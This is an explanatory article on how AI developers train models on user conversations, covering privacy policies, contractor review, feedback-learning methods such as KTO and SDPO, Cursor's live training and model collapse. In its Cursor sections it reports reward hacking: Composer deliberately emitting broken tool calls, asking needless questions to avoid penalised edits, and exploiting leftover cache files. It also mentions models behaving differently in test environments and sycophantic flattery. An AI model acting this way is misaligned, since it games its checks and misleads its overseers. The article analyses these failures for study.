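# Training language models on user conversations: feedback loops, model collapse and auditability

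## How conversations with a chatbot become training data

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as do coding assistants such as Codex and Claude Code. The companies that develop them train each new model on text from many sources, including conversations between users and earlier models. The new model then has its own conversations with users, which the company can use to train the next model. This cycle, in which a model's outputs affect the training data of later versions, is called a feedback loop.

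Developers want these conversations partly because other text is running short. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry that has already scraped as much English from the web as it can and now pays publishers for more. Users keep producing new conversations at almost no cost to the developer, and these conversations concern the tasks people actually bring to the product.

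### Pretraining, post-training and checkpoints

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next token. Billions of numbers called weights determine those probabilities, and training adjusts the weights.

In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large corpus, much of it from the web. At each position, the model receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is zero when p is 1, about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average penalty. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions, because a question on the web is often followed by more questions.

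Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. One method keeps the same penalty for poor predictions but trains the model on good replies to requests, written by people or other models. In another method, the model writes its own replies, each reply gets a numerical score called the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. The score can come from a user's rating, an automatic test (such as whether code runs), or a second model that grades the reply.

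The developer periodically saves the model's weights as a checkpoint, which the company can release to the public, train further, or both. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists data preparation, pretraining and post-training as stages, followed by "ongoing evaluation and improvement after deployment". User conversations become available in that last stage, though a company may use them in any of the earlier stages of the next model.

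### One conversation, step by step

Suppose a woman with a free ChatGPT account wants to dispute a hospital bill. She uploads the bill and asks for a letter. She finds the first draft too aggressive, so she asks for a milder one, copies the second draft and clicks the thumbs-up button. The click is explicit feedback, a judgement she gives on purpose. Asking for a new draft and copying the second are implicit feedback, from which a company can infer a judgement she never stated.

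The company that runs the chatbot first stores the conversation. OpenAI, for example, keeps content on its own systems and those of its service providers. A company may store much more than the visible text. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google also collects the model's thinking steps, the user's device type and general location, and data from connected apps.

Next, the conversation must be eligible for training under OpenAI's rules. Conversations on personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts are eligible unless the user has opted out, according to OpenAI's help article *What if I want to keep my history on*. The woman's files are eligible along with her messages. Even if she had opted out, her thumbs-up could have made this one conversation eligible, because OpenAI reserves the right in *How your data is used to improve model performance* to train on the entire conversation around any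 reply that a user rates.

To remove identifying details, a developer has to cut the link between the conversation and the account, and also remove details from the text itself. According to *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, does the first automatically and uses software to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data" in the text. The second task is harder. A program can find the name and account number on a hospital bill, but a rare diagnosis, a small town and an admission date may together identify one person. King and colleagues also object that people reveal themselves to chatbots through context. Of the six companies whose policies they read, only Microsoft named the kinds of personal detail it strips from chats before training.

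The developer then selects from the remaining conversations. Common filters remove duplicates, spam, broken exchanges and material the model should not imitate. However, Jennifer King, who led the Stanford study, told ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that outsiders do not know which data the companies remove or how they clean the rest.

If the hospital conversation survives, a developer has several ways to use it:

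- The second draft can serve as an example to imitate. Text by the old model then passes directly into the new one.
- The two drafts can form a pair, with the second as the winner, from which the developer derives a reward signal.
- The developer can keep only the woman's request, have the new checkpoint write fresh answers, and let experts or another model score them.
- The request can go into a test that measures the next checkpoint without changing its weights.
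- A conversation that a safety system flags can train other models altogether. In Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company says it may use flagged chats to train the models of its safeguards team, and this does not depend on the user's training setting.

These uses affect the feedback loop in very different ways, but the sentence "we may use your content to train our models" covers nearly all of them.

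Finally, the developer trains, tests and releases the new checkpoint, and people start new conversations with it. From this point the woman can delete her chat but cannot take back what the model learned from it. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, withdrawing permission keeps a user's chats out of future training, but the data stays in training runs already in progress and in finished models.

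### The people who read the chats

People often read stored conversations before they are used for training. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported, based on leaked internal documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and to rate and criticise the chatbot's replies (Cox, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*). The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information beforehand but conceded that sensitive details can get through.

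Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI strips out personal information with a model it calls Privacy Filter. OpenAI says the model can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. Constantin also reports that reviewers can see, above the prompt, a summary of what ChatGPT has stored in memory about the user, which sometimes shows earlier uses of the chatbot and where the person may live. This summary gives reviewers much of the context that removing names is meant to take away.

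404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users about this. The company did not answer before publication and afterwards pointed to a help page. King and colleagues had found human review disclosed in OpenAI's documents in May 2025, but they had to read six documents to cover the company's practices, so few users would see the disclosure. OpenAI's current page lists model improvement among the reasons staff and service providers may read chats, "unless you have opted out".

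The other companies also use human reviewers. Google's reviewers judge whether a reply was poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest a better one, which Google uses to improve its models. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it uses human review, and Constantin reports that this applies to users who have switched the training setting on. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company limits the personal information contractors see, though those working on personalisation projects may see some. King and colleagues cite reporters who identified at least one real person from chats that Meta's contractors had reviewed.

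Human review affects the feedback loop as well as privacy. The documents Cox saw show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. A reviewer may mark down a flattering answer when the user who received it probably would not have. The training data therefore combines what users liked with what paid reviewers, following the company's instructions, thought users should have received.

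### What the providers permit

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish fairly exact rules for consumer accounts.

| Company | Training on consumer chats | How to stop it | How long the company keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | On by default | Switch in Data Controls; temporary chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; longer for security or legal reasons, or if already de-identified |
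| Anthropic (Claude) | User picks a setting at sign-up | Switch in Privacy Settings; incognito chats | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training; otherwise a 30-day period |
| Google (Gemini) | On by default for adults, as of March 2025 | Turn off Keep Activity; temporary chats | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to 3 years for chats that humans reviewed; 72 hours with Keep Activity off |

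The default settings have important exceptions. Deleting a Gemini chat does not delete the copy that a reviewer has seen. If a user sends feedback with Keep Activity off, Google receives up to 24 hours of preceding chats, including uploads. Google also notes that its settings do not control whether it anonymises chats and uses the resulting data to improve its services. Anthropic keeps a conversation for up to five years if the user rates a reply in it, and keeps flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years. At all three companies, pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button gives the company more data than ordinary use does. As a result, people who like to rate things are probably over-represented in the data.

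Anthropic's place in the table is recent. Until September 2025, it trained on consumer chats only if the user had expressly opted in. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that users of Anthropic's Free, Pro and Max plans would have to choose whether to allow training on their chats. New users would choose at sign-up. Existing users would choose in a pop-up window and had until October 8, 2025, after which they could not keep using Claude without making a selection. For those who agreed, retention went from 30 days to five years. Anthropic presents this as giving users a choice, while King and colleagues count it as a move to training by default. Both descriptions are partly right, since every user is shown the question but, on the researchers' reading, those who click through without changing anything have their chats used for training.

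Meta's rules are less clear. The company states on its transparency pages that people's interactions allow "continuous improvement of AI features". King and colleagues found no clear way to opt out in May 2025 and no fixed retention period, only a promise to keep information as long as Meta needs it. Axios reported in *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) that only users in Brazil and Europe could opt out, although Meta said it would leave deleted chats out of future training.

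xAI, which runs the chatbot Grok, offers a switch. On the social network X, where many people use Grok, the box that permits training on posts and Grok conversations came ticked when X introduced it, as TechRadar's *X is now using your posts (and more) to train its Grok* reported. AARP, the American association for older people, was still explaining in July 2026 how to untick it. Users in Europe can also object in their settings, according to xAI's *Europe Privacy Policy Addendum*. The company's privacy policy, in the wording that the policy tracker ConductAtlas recorded in August 2026, promises to delete a chat within 30 days of the user's request, with exceptions for legal, compliance and safety purposes.

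Business customers get different terms. OpenAI does not train by default on content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces or from its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. Anthropic exempts Claude for Work, its government and education products and its API from the 2025 change. Google said in April 2025 that it did not train on Gemini chats from work accounts or have humans review them. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which organisations get privacy by default while consumers must ask for it or cannot get it. The terms depend on the type of account, so a programmer who works on her employer's code through a personal Claude Pro plan falls under the consumer terms. When someone writes to a shop through a chat that uses Meta's AI, Meta may use the messages to improve its AI, even though the recipient is a business.

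The Stanford study is still the broadest comparison. It covers 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but most of them date from May 2025 and it left out xAI. The broad pattern has held since then, but details have changed. Google now lets users keep Gemini activity indefinitely, up from a maximum of 36 months. OpenAI lets the parent or guardian of a linked teenage account decide about training, which the researchers had found its policies did not address. Facebook brought AI features under its general privacy policy in December 2025, and Naidu (2025) notes in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that the policy now covers prompts, responses and feedback to the AI. Anthropic revised its policy in January and July 2026 and says in *Updates to our Privacy Policy* that users still control whether it trains on their conversations.

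All of these documents describe what a company may do, but not how much of the data it uses or for what. Under the same policy, a company with permission to train on a billion conversations might use a few hundred thousand for post-training and a few thousand for tests, or put most of them into pretraining. OpenAI and Anthropic give no such figures on the pages that set out their rules. Project Lily is better evidence because it shows one definite use, contractors rating replies, but it does not show what share of ChatGPT's training depends on it.

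### From the self-feeding chatbot to BlenderBot 3

The idea of training a chatbot on its own conversations is older than ChatGPT. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a "self-feeding chatbot" at Facebook. They had about 131,000 training examples from conversations between pairs of crowdworkers. They trained a first version on 20,000 of these and kept the full set for later comparisons. The chatbot then talked with crowdworkers, while a second network estimated how satisfied each person was from what they had just written. If the estimate was above 0.5, the system saved the person's next message as a new example to imitate. If it was below 0.5, the chatbot apologised, asked what it should have said instead, and saved the answer as a different kind of example.

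Hancock and colleagues tested whether the chatbot could pick the right reply out of 20. When trained on 20,000 of the original examples, it chose correctly 30.3% of the time, and adding 60,000 new examples of each kind raised that to 39.7%. When it was trained on all 131,000 original examples, the new ones raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, from 44.7% to 46.3%. The satisfaction network needed only 1,000 rated examples to work well, because messages like "What are you talking about?" are easy to classify.

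In a side experiment relevant to later systems, the researchers used the chatbot's own replies as the examples to imitate, and accuracy fell from 30.3% to 19.3%. When they kept only the replies with good satisfaction scores, accuracy still fell, but to 22.7%. This was a tiny model that ranked ready-made sentences, so the percentages do not carry over to a modern chatbot. Still, the resulting decision to train on what the human says, and not on the chatbot's replies, was sound.

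Meta, formerly Facebook, brought this approach to the public in August 2022 with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters on a website open to adults in the United States. Visitors could give a reply a thumbs up or down and say what was wrong with it. Meta collected conversations from those who consented, to improve later versions and to share with other researchers. ChatGPT appeared three months later and was soon generating far more conversations.

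### Three loops

"The model trains on its own conversations" can refer to three different processes, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others.

In the first loop, a model learns from text that it or an earlier version wrote. The hospital letter enters the training set, and the next checkpoint learns to write letters like it. This can happen even if users don't react. A developer can break the loop by discarding the model's replies, as Hancock and colleagues did.

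In the second loop, users' choices determine which outputs the model learns from. The woman preferred the milder draft. If most people do, later models will write mild letters, even for people who would be better served by a firm one. Discarding the old model's text does not break this loop, because the reward signal can still reflect the preference.

In the third feedback loop, the model influences the users who rate it. Someone who has read several hundred letters by a chatbot may start to write like it, expect its tone or trust it more, and their later ratings will then partly reflect that influence. This is hard to detect from conversation logs, because ratings may rise from one year to the next if the model improves, its users adapt to it, or dissatisfied users leave.

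## Methods that turn user reactions into model updates

Before a thumbs-up or a complaint can change a model's weights, the developer has to match it to a reply and convert it into either text for the model to imitate or a score that training tries to increase.

Chat logs contain many reactions but little praise. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Only 1.25% of the messages expressed praise or satisfaction. In 26.5%, the user asked for another attempt and indicated what had been missing or wrong, and in 4.8% the user repeated the request. The rest were opening requests and new topics. Training only on praise would therefore discard most of the feedback in these conversations.

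### Imitating good exchanges

The simplest method is to train the model on replies that users seemed to like, using the same loss function as in pretraining. This makes every token in those replies more probable, including any mistakes, so the result depends heavily on which replies the developer chooses.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, tested imitation without any such choice. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on ChatGPT's replies in WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat in which users had reacted to the answers. Qwen3-4B's win rate fell from 37.9% to 18.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a word limit, fell from 81.9% to 73.2%. Some of the replies came from older and weaker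 models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

Choosing replies by the user's reaction can also fail, because people are polite. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran small simulated shopping agents that attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. One judge was a separate model that read the customer's request and reaction but never saw the result. It counted polite thanks after failed purchases as approval, and three of the five agents collapsed after the first night's training. An improved judge first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five agents performed similarly to agents trained on the true outcomes, but by day 60 they had declined to the level of agents that judged their own work. Across 97 two-week runs, agents with more failures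 among their training examples ended up worse, with a rank correlation of −0.81. The models were tiny and the customers simulated, so a commercial chatbot might decline much more slowly or not at all.

### Learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels

Imitation does not use thumbs-down ratings. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that does train on bad answers, needs two answers to the same request and a judgement about which is better. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Most users see one answer and click one button, so their feedback does not include the pair DPO needs.

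Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a method that needs only one binary label per answer. KTO compares the model with a frozen copy saved before this round of training. For a request x and an answer y, it computes

r = log [ probability of y under the current model / probability of y under the frozen copy ].

At the start r is zero, and it becomes positive if training makes the answer more probable. KTO also estimates z₀, a measure of how far the model has drifted from the copy overall. The loss, which training lowers, is then

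- λ_D · [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] for an answer with a thumbs-up
- λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] for an answer with a thumbs-down.

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and β controls how soon the curve flattens. The two λ values let the developer give more weight to whichever label is rarer. Training pushes r above z₀ for liked answers and below it for disliked ones. Without z₀, a model could lower the loss with a crude change, such as making all long answers more probable. With z₀ subtracted, such a change would barely lower the loss, because it also raises z₀.

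The S-shape makes KTO less sensitive to wrong labels. With β at 0.1, an answer for which r − z₀ is −50 has about one thirty-eighth of the influence on r that it would have if r − z₀ were zero. If a user accidentally clicks thumbs-up on an answer that training has made very improbable, the click barely changes the weights. A correct label on an unusual answer also has little effect, and Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may fail to learn difficult but necessary cases.

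In the researchers' experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a model trained with KTO scored 53.5%, compared with 40.0% for one trained with DPO on the same data. KTO still beat DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and reweighted the rest, which is encouraging for products where one kind of feedback is scarce. However, they got most of their labels by splitting existing preference pairs into a "good" and a "bad" answer. People had made those judgements by comparing answers, so the judgements were probably more careful than clicks in a chat window.

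### Meta's reinforcement learning from conversations

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used the wording of complaints as well as the fact that someone had complained. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model, and had a language model summarise each user's preferences from past conversations into what they called a persona.

In the first method, the model rewrites an unsatisfactory reply to address the user's complaint. For example, if the user asked for more statistics, the rewrite includes them. The rewrite and the original form a pair for DPO, with the rewrite as the preferred reply. A reward model, a second model that scores replies, filters out pairs in which the rewrite scores lower than the original.

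The second method covers requests that drew no complaint. The model generates 64 answers to each request, and a reward model scores them with the persona as an additional input. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair.

To test the trained models, the researchers held back conversations from 100 users and asked OpenAI's o3 whether each user would prefer the new answer or ChatGPT's original. They also trained comparison models without the personal information. One learned from rewrites made without the complaint, and another from rewards calculated without the persona.

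| Training method | Preferred to ChatGPT's original answer | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites using the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Rewards that ignore the persona | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Rewards that use the persona | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Rewriting without the complaint accounted for most of the improvement on the user test. It added 13.8 points, and including the complaint added another 5.7. On AlpacaEval, which is not tailored to particular users, personal information added less than a point with either method. In a human study, ten participants preferred the two trained models to the original Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons, but the study did not separate the effect of the users' words from the effect of extra training.

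The rewriting method gained 23.4 points on the user test with filtering, but only 2.5 without it. The data included harmful requests and feedback that contradicted what the user had said earlier, and the reward model filtered out much of this. The resulting model therefore reflects what the reward model scores highly as well as what users prefer.

Jin and colleagues also reported that average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. For this experiment they simulated users who pointed out mistakes in mathematical solutions, using errors that human annotators had already marked, whereas real users would sometimes complain about correct steps. The training data was fixed, so the results concern one pass through old conversations. The researchers expect a live loop to bring larger gains but did not run one.

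### Learning from the user's next message

Kleine Buening and colleagues developed self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which trains the model towards the answer it would have given if it had seen the user's next message. This lets the model learn from complaints without a reward model or a rewritten answer.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "YES" or "NO". The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that the answer should have been one word. SDPO runs the model over its old answer twice, once with the original request and once with the complaint added. For each token it computes

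A = log(probability with the complaint) − log(probability without it).

Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.5 originally and 0.05 with the complaint added to the context. Then A is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the comma less probable. A token whose probability rises with the complaint gets a positive A and becomes more probable. One short message can therefore correct the superfluous words without changing the right answer, whereas a thumbs-down would apply to the whole reply.

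The researchers trained on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which contained about 50,000 replies with a follow-up. For comparison, they also trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations. The results for Qwen3-8B were as follows:

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
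| ArenaHard-v2, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, an exam of knowledge and reasoning | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

These gains are modest, and random conversations produced smaller gains than selected ones. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved by 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on the mathematics and coding test. SDPO depends on the model's ability to work out what a complaint implies, and small models are worse at this. The logged answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the data was off-policy and the calculation was only an approximation.

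SDPO adapted much faster to a single simulated user. When that user wanted short, casual answers for beginners, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. When the researchers reversed a user's preferences, the model soon reversed its style too. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that people could exploit this to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, since SDPO cannot distinguish an honest correction from a malicious one. SDPO largely ignores irrelevant messages, though. When a user asked for an email and then asked a multiplication question, the values of A were close to zero.

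### Why chat feedback is noisy

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) concluded in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that feedback in chat logs reveals a good deal about users but is an unreliable training signal. They studied two collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS, the second of which comes from a website where people compare chatbots. In LMSYS, requests that led to praise were lower in quality than random requests. Many came from people trying to get a model to break its safety rules, who praised it when it complied. In WildChat, praise more often followed good answers to demanding requests, so the value of praise depends on who is using the product and why.

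Even detecting feedback is difficult. When GPT-4o-mini labelled user messages as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither, its labels matched the human labels only 55% of the time on fully annotated conversations. The WildChat percentages from Jin and colleagues also depend on automatic labels, though from a larger model, and may contain similar errors.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints helps. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, either from the request alone or from the request and the complaint together, and trained Vicuna-7B, an older open model, to imitate them. With WildChat data, including the complaint raised Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it lowered the score from 28.0 to 23.4, below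 the 26.0 the model had scored before any of this training. KTO also gave mixed results on the same logs, improving one model but lowering another's WildBench score.

One explanation they offer is that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at users' unstated wishes. If someone asks for a summary and then wants examples, training on a summary with examples may lead the model to add them for people who wanted only a summary. This could also explain why Jin and colleagues got better results from complaints. Jin's team removed poor rewrites and tested whether answers suited particular users, while WildBench mostly tests whether a model follows detailed requests.

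*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes SLIFT, a system that tries to decide how widely each piece of feedback should apply. SLIFT splits a user's message into parts and compares each part with the original request. Suppose a user asks for an explanation, then sends a reply that corrects a fact, asks for a kitchen analogy and requests an unrelated poem. SLIFT uses the correction to change the model's default behaviour, because every good explanation needs the correct fact. It treats the analogy as optional, because it would suit only some readers. It learns nothing from the request for a poem.

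SLIFT stores the changes in two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen model. One adapter generates the first answer and is trained with a version of SDPO on necessary corrections, meaning feedback that justifies changing the model's answers for everyone. The other takes the request and that answer as input, and either leaves the answer unchanged or suggests an optional improvement. Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the parts of real feedback as necessary corrections, 43% as optional and 38% as unusable.

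With simulated feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score on MemoryBench, a test of learning from past interactions, from 49.2 to 55.9, while ordinary SDPO raised it to 49.6. With real feedback, the larger Ministral3-14B gained only about one percentage point on similar unseen requests, although its IFEval score rose by nearly four. Li and colleagues found fully usable feedback in 97% of the simulated tasks but only 50% of the real ones. Experiments with simulated users, including those on personalisation with SDPO, therefore probably make learning from feedback look easier than it is.

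### Cursor's live training

All these experiments used old logs or simulated users. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, updates models from the reactions of its actual customers. It began with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the principle with a simplified reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

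0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Tab should therefore make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size; otherwise, a model could score well by offering only trivial edits.

Training on such rewards needs on-policy data, because reactions to an old checkpoint do not show how users would react to the new one. Cursor therefore released a new checkpoint and collected data from it every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If people used the editor equally often, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came mostly from dropping suggestions they would have rejected.

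In March 2026, Cursor described a similar system for Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Composer learns mainly in simulated coding environments, but these cannot reproduce the person giving the instructions, so Cursor also trains it on real use (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions, converts the responses into reward signals and adjusts all of the model's weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and releases it if nothing important has become worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day.

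The tests before release include CursorBench, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes. The benchmark's tasks come from the work of Cursor's engineers and require a median of 181 changed lines of code. Cursor has separate tests for habits such as editing code when the user only asked a question.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. The share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of users or a margin of error. Faster responses may also have made users less irritable, even if the code was no better. Since Cursor also computes its training rewards from user reactions, the test is good evidence that training improved those reactions but weaker evidence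 that it improved the code.

### Two ways Composer avoided penalties

Live training also taught Composer two forms of reward hacking, meaning ways to improve the reward without doing the task better.

The first involved tool calls, the formatted commands Composer uses to open files or run programs. Training penalized Composer when it attempted a hard task properly and failed, but Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so broken calls carried no penalty. Composer learned to produce them deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the training data as negative examples.

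The second involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so bad code could lower it, while a question contained no code to penalise. Composer began to ask questions when an edit was risky. An agent should ask when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward, asking more questions never became a disadvantage. The share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

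Both failures arose because doing nothing useful was safer than trying. Tab's reward has the same feature by design, since it is zero when Tab shows no suggestion and negative when the user rejects one. That works for optional suggestions, but someone who asks an agent to fix a bug needs it to attempt the fix.

### What users can and cannot catch

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want working software and will object, so each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report". Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake and try tricks there that it does not use in production.

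The argument is sound for faults that users notice. If Composer stops editing files, a programmer sees at once that the work is not done. But Cursor discovered the clarifying questions through its statistics, and Jackson and colleagues do not report that user complaints exposed either of the two failures, both of which the reward had encouraged.

Users don't notice many of the faults in code they ask for. A program may run correctly and still contain a security hole, or give wrong results for an input nobody has tried. The user keeps the edit and doesn't complain, so the edit would count as a success on the two main measures in Cursor's A/B test.

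Kongsilp tested this problem directly on τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark. Customers see the conversation but not the company's database, so they cannot check whether the agent did what it promised. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Better interpretation would not have helped, because the customers did not know that anything was wrong. Sometimes users do see a fault and like it, as with the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

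Simulated tasks have hidden faults too, but the developer can inspect everything the model did in them. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks where the company deleted a feature from a program and asked the model to rebuild it. In one case the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found these shortcuts with monitoring agents that examined the model's work. A developer who trains on live feedback needs similar checks for faults that users miss, such as security scans and tests that neither the user nor the model has seen.

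## Model collapse when models train on model-written text

When a developer trains on an edit with a hidden bug, the next model learns to write similar bugs. Model-written text also has faults that nobody can see in a single reply, such as a word that appears slightly too rarely or a kind of answer that no longer appears. A model trained on that text inherits these faults and adds its own. Model collapse is the degradation that results when developers repeat this over several rounds. Researchers disagree about how serious it is, mainly because they define it differently and make different assumptions about whether older data stay in the training set.

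### Fitting a bell curve again and again

The simplest example uses a bell curve instead of a language model. Suppose a statistician measures the length of 100 human-written letters and fits a bell curve to the results. The curve has a mean and a variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. She then discards the letters, draws 100 new lengths at random from the curve, fits a second curve to those, and keeps repeating the process.

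Maximum likelihood, the usual method, picks the curve under which the sample would have been most probable. For n lengths x₁ … xₙ with average x̄, the variance of that curve is

s² = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².

This estimate is slightly too small on average. If μ is the true mean and σ² the true variance, then

(1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − μ)² = s² + (x̄ − μ)².

The left side averages σ². The last term averages σ²/n, because the sample average misses the true mean by chance. That leaves σ²(n − 1)/n for s². The next round starts from this smaller variance and loses another 1/n of it, so after t rounds the expected variance is

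σ² · ((n − 1)/n)ᵗ.

With n = 100, each round removes 1%, and about 37% remains after 100 rounds. With n = 10,000, 99% remains.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in each variance estimate but does not prevent collapse. Each round then multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one, but a rise and a fall of the same percentage do not cancel. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall, for example, leaves 99% of the variance. With n = 100, a typical chain keeps only about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds, while a few chains with very large variances keep the average across chains at 100%. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance goes to zero in the long run even with this corrected estimate. The mean also drifts, and after t rounds its expected squared distance from the true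 mean is tσ²/n. With n = 100, this equals the original variance, σ², after 100 rounds.

Rare words and phrases disappear in a similar way. Suppose one sentence in 10,000 contains a certain idiom and the developer samples 10,000 sentences. The chance that the idiom is missing is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, again about 37%. If it is missing and the next model copies the frequencies in its sample, the idiom has a probability of zero and can never return. A real language model gives some probability to phrases it has not seen, so the idiom could still return.

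Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare material early collapse. In late collapse, the model's output varies little and bears little resemblance to the original data. They name two causes besides sampling error. The model may be too simple for the data, like a single bell curve fitted to the lengths of a mixture of short notes and long letters, or the training procedure may introduce errors.

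### The experiment in *Nature*

The same paper, published in *Nature*, made model collapse widely known. Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125M, a small open model from Meta with 125 million weights, on a collection of real Wikipedia articles. This lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is the exponential of the average penalty −log p used in pretraining. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

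The researchers then gave the trained model the articles in blocks of 64 tokens, and it generated a 64-token continuation for each block. They trained the next generation of the model on these continuations, which made up a dataset as large as the original. They repeated the process for several generations and ran each experiment five times.

When they kept none of the original data, perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28. The chain presumably started below 34 because it began with the best of the trained models. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly. Even 28 is far better than 115, so the later models had still learned a good deal about Wikipedia from model-written text.

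The damage is more obvious in the samples. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while the fifth generation wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. Later generations produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, which made the output more uniform. They also introduced errors that the first model would almost never have produced.

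The experiment is a poor guide to the speed of collapse in a modern chatbot. The model was tiny, and it generated its text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so drops unusual wording even before retraining. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, note a similar effect when developers generate text with settings that favour probable tokens.

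### Replacing the data or adding to it

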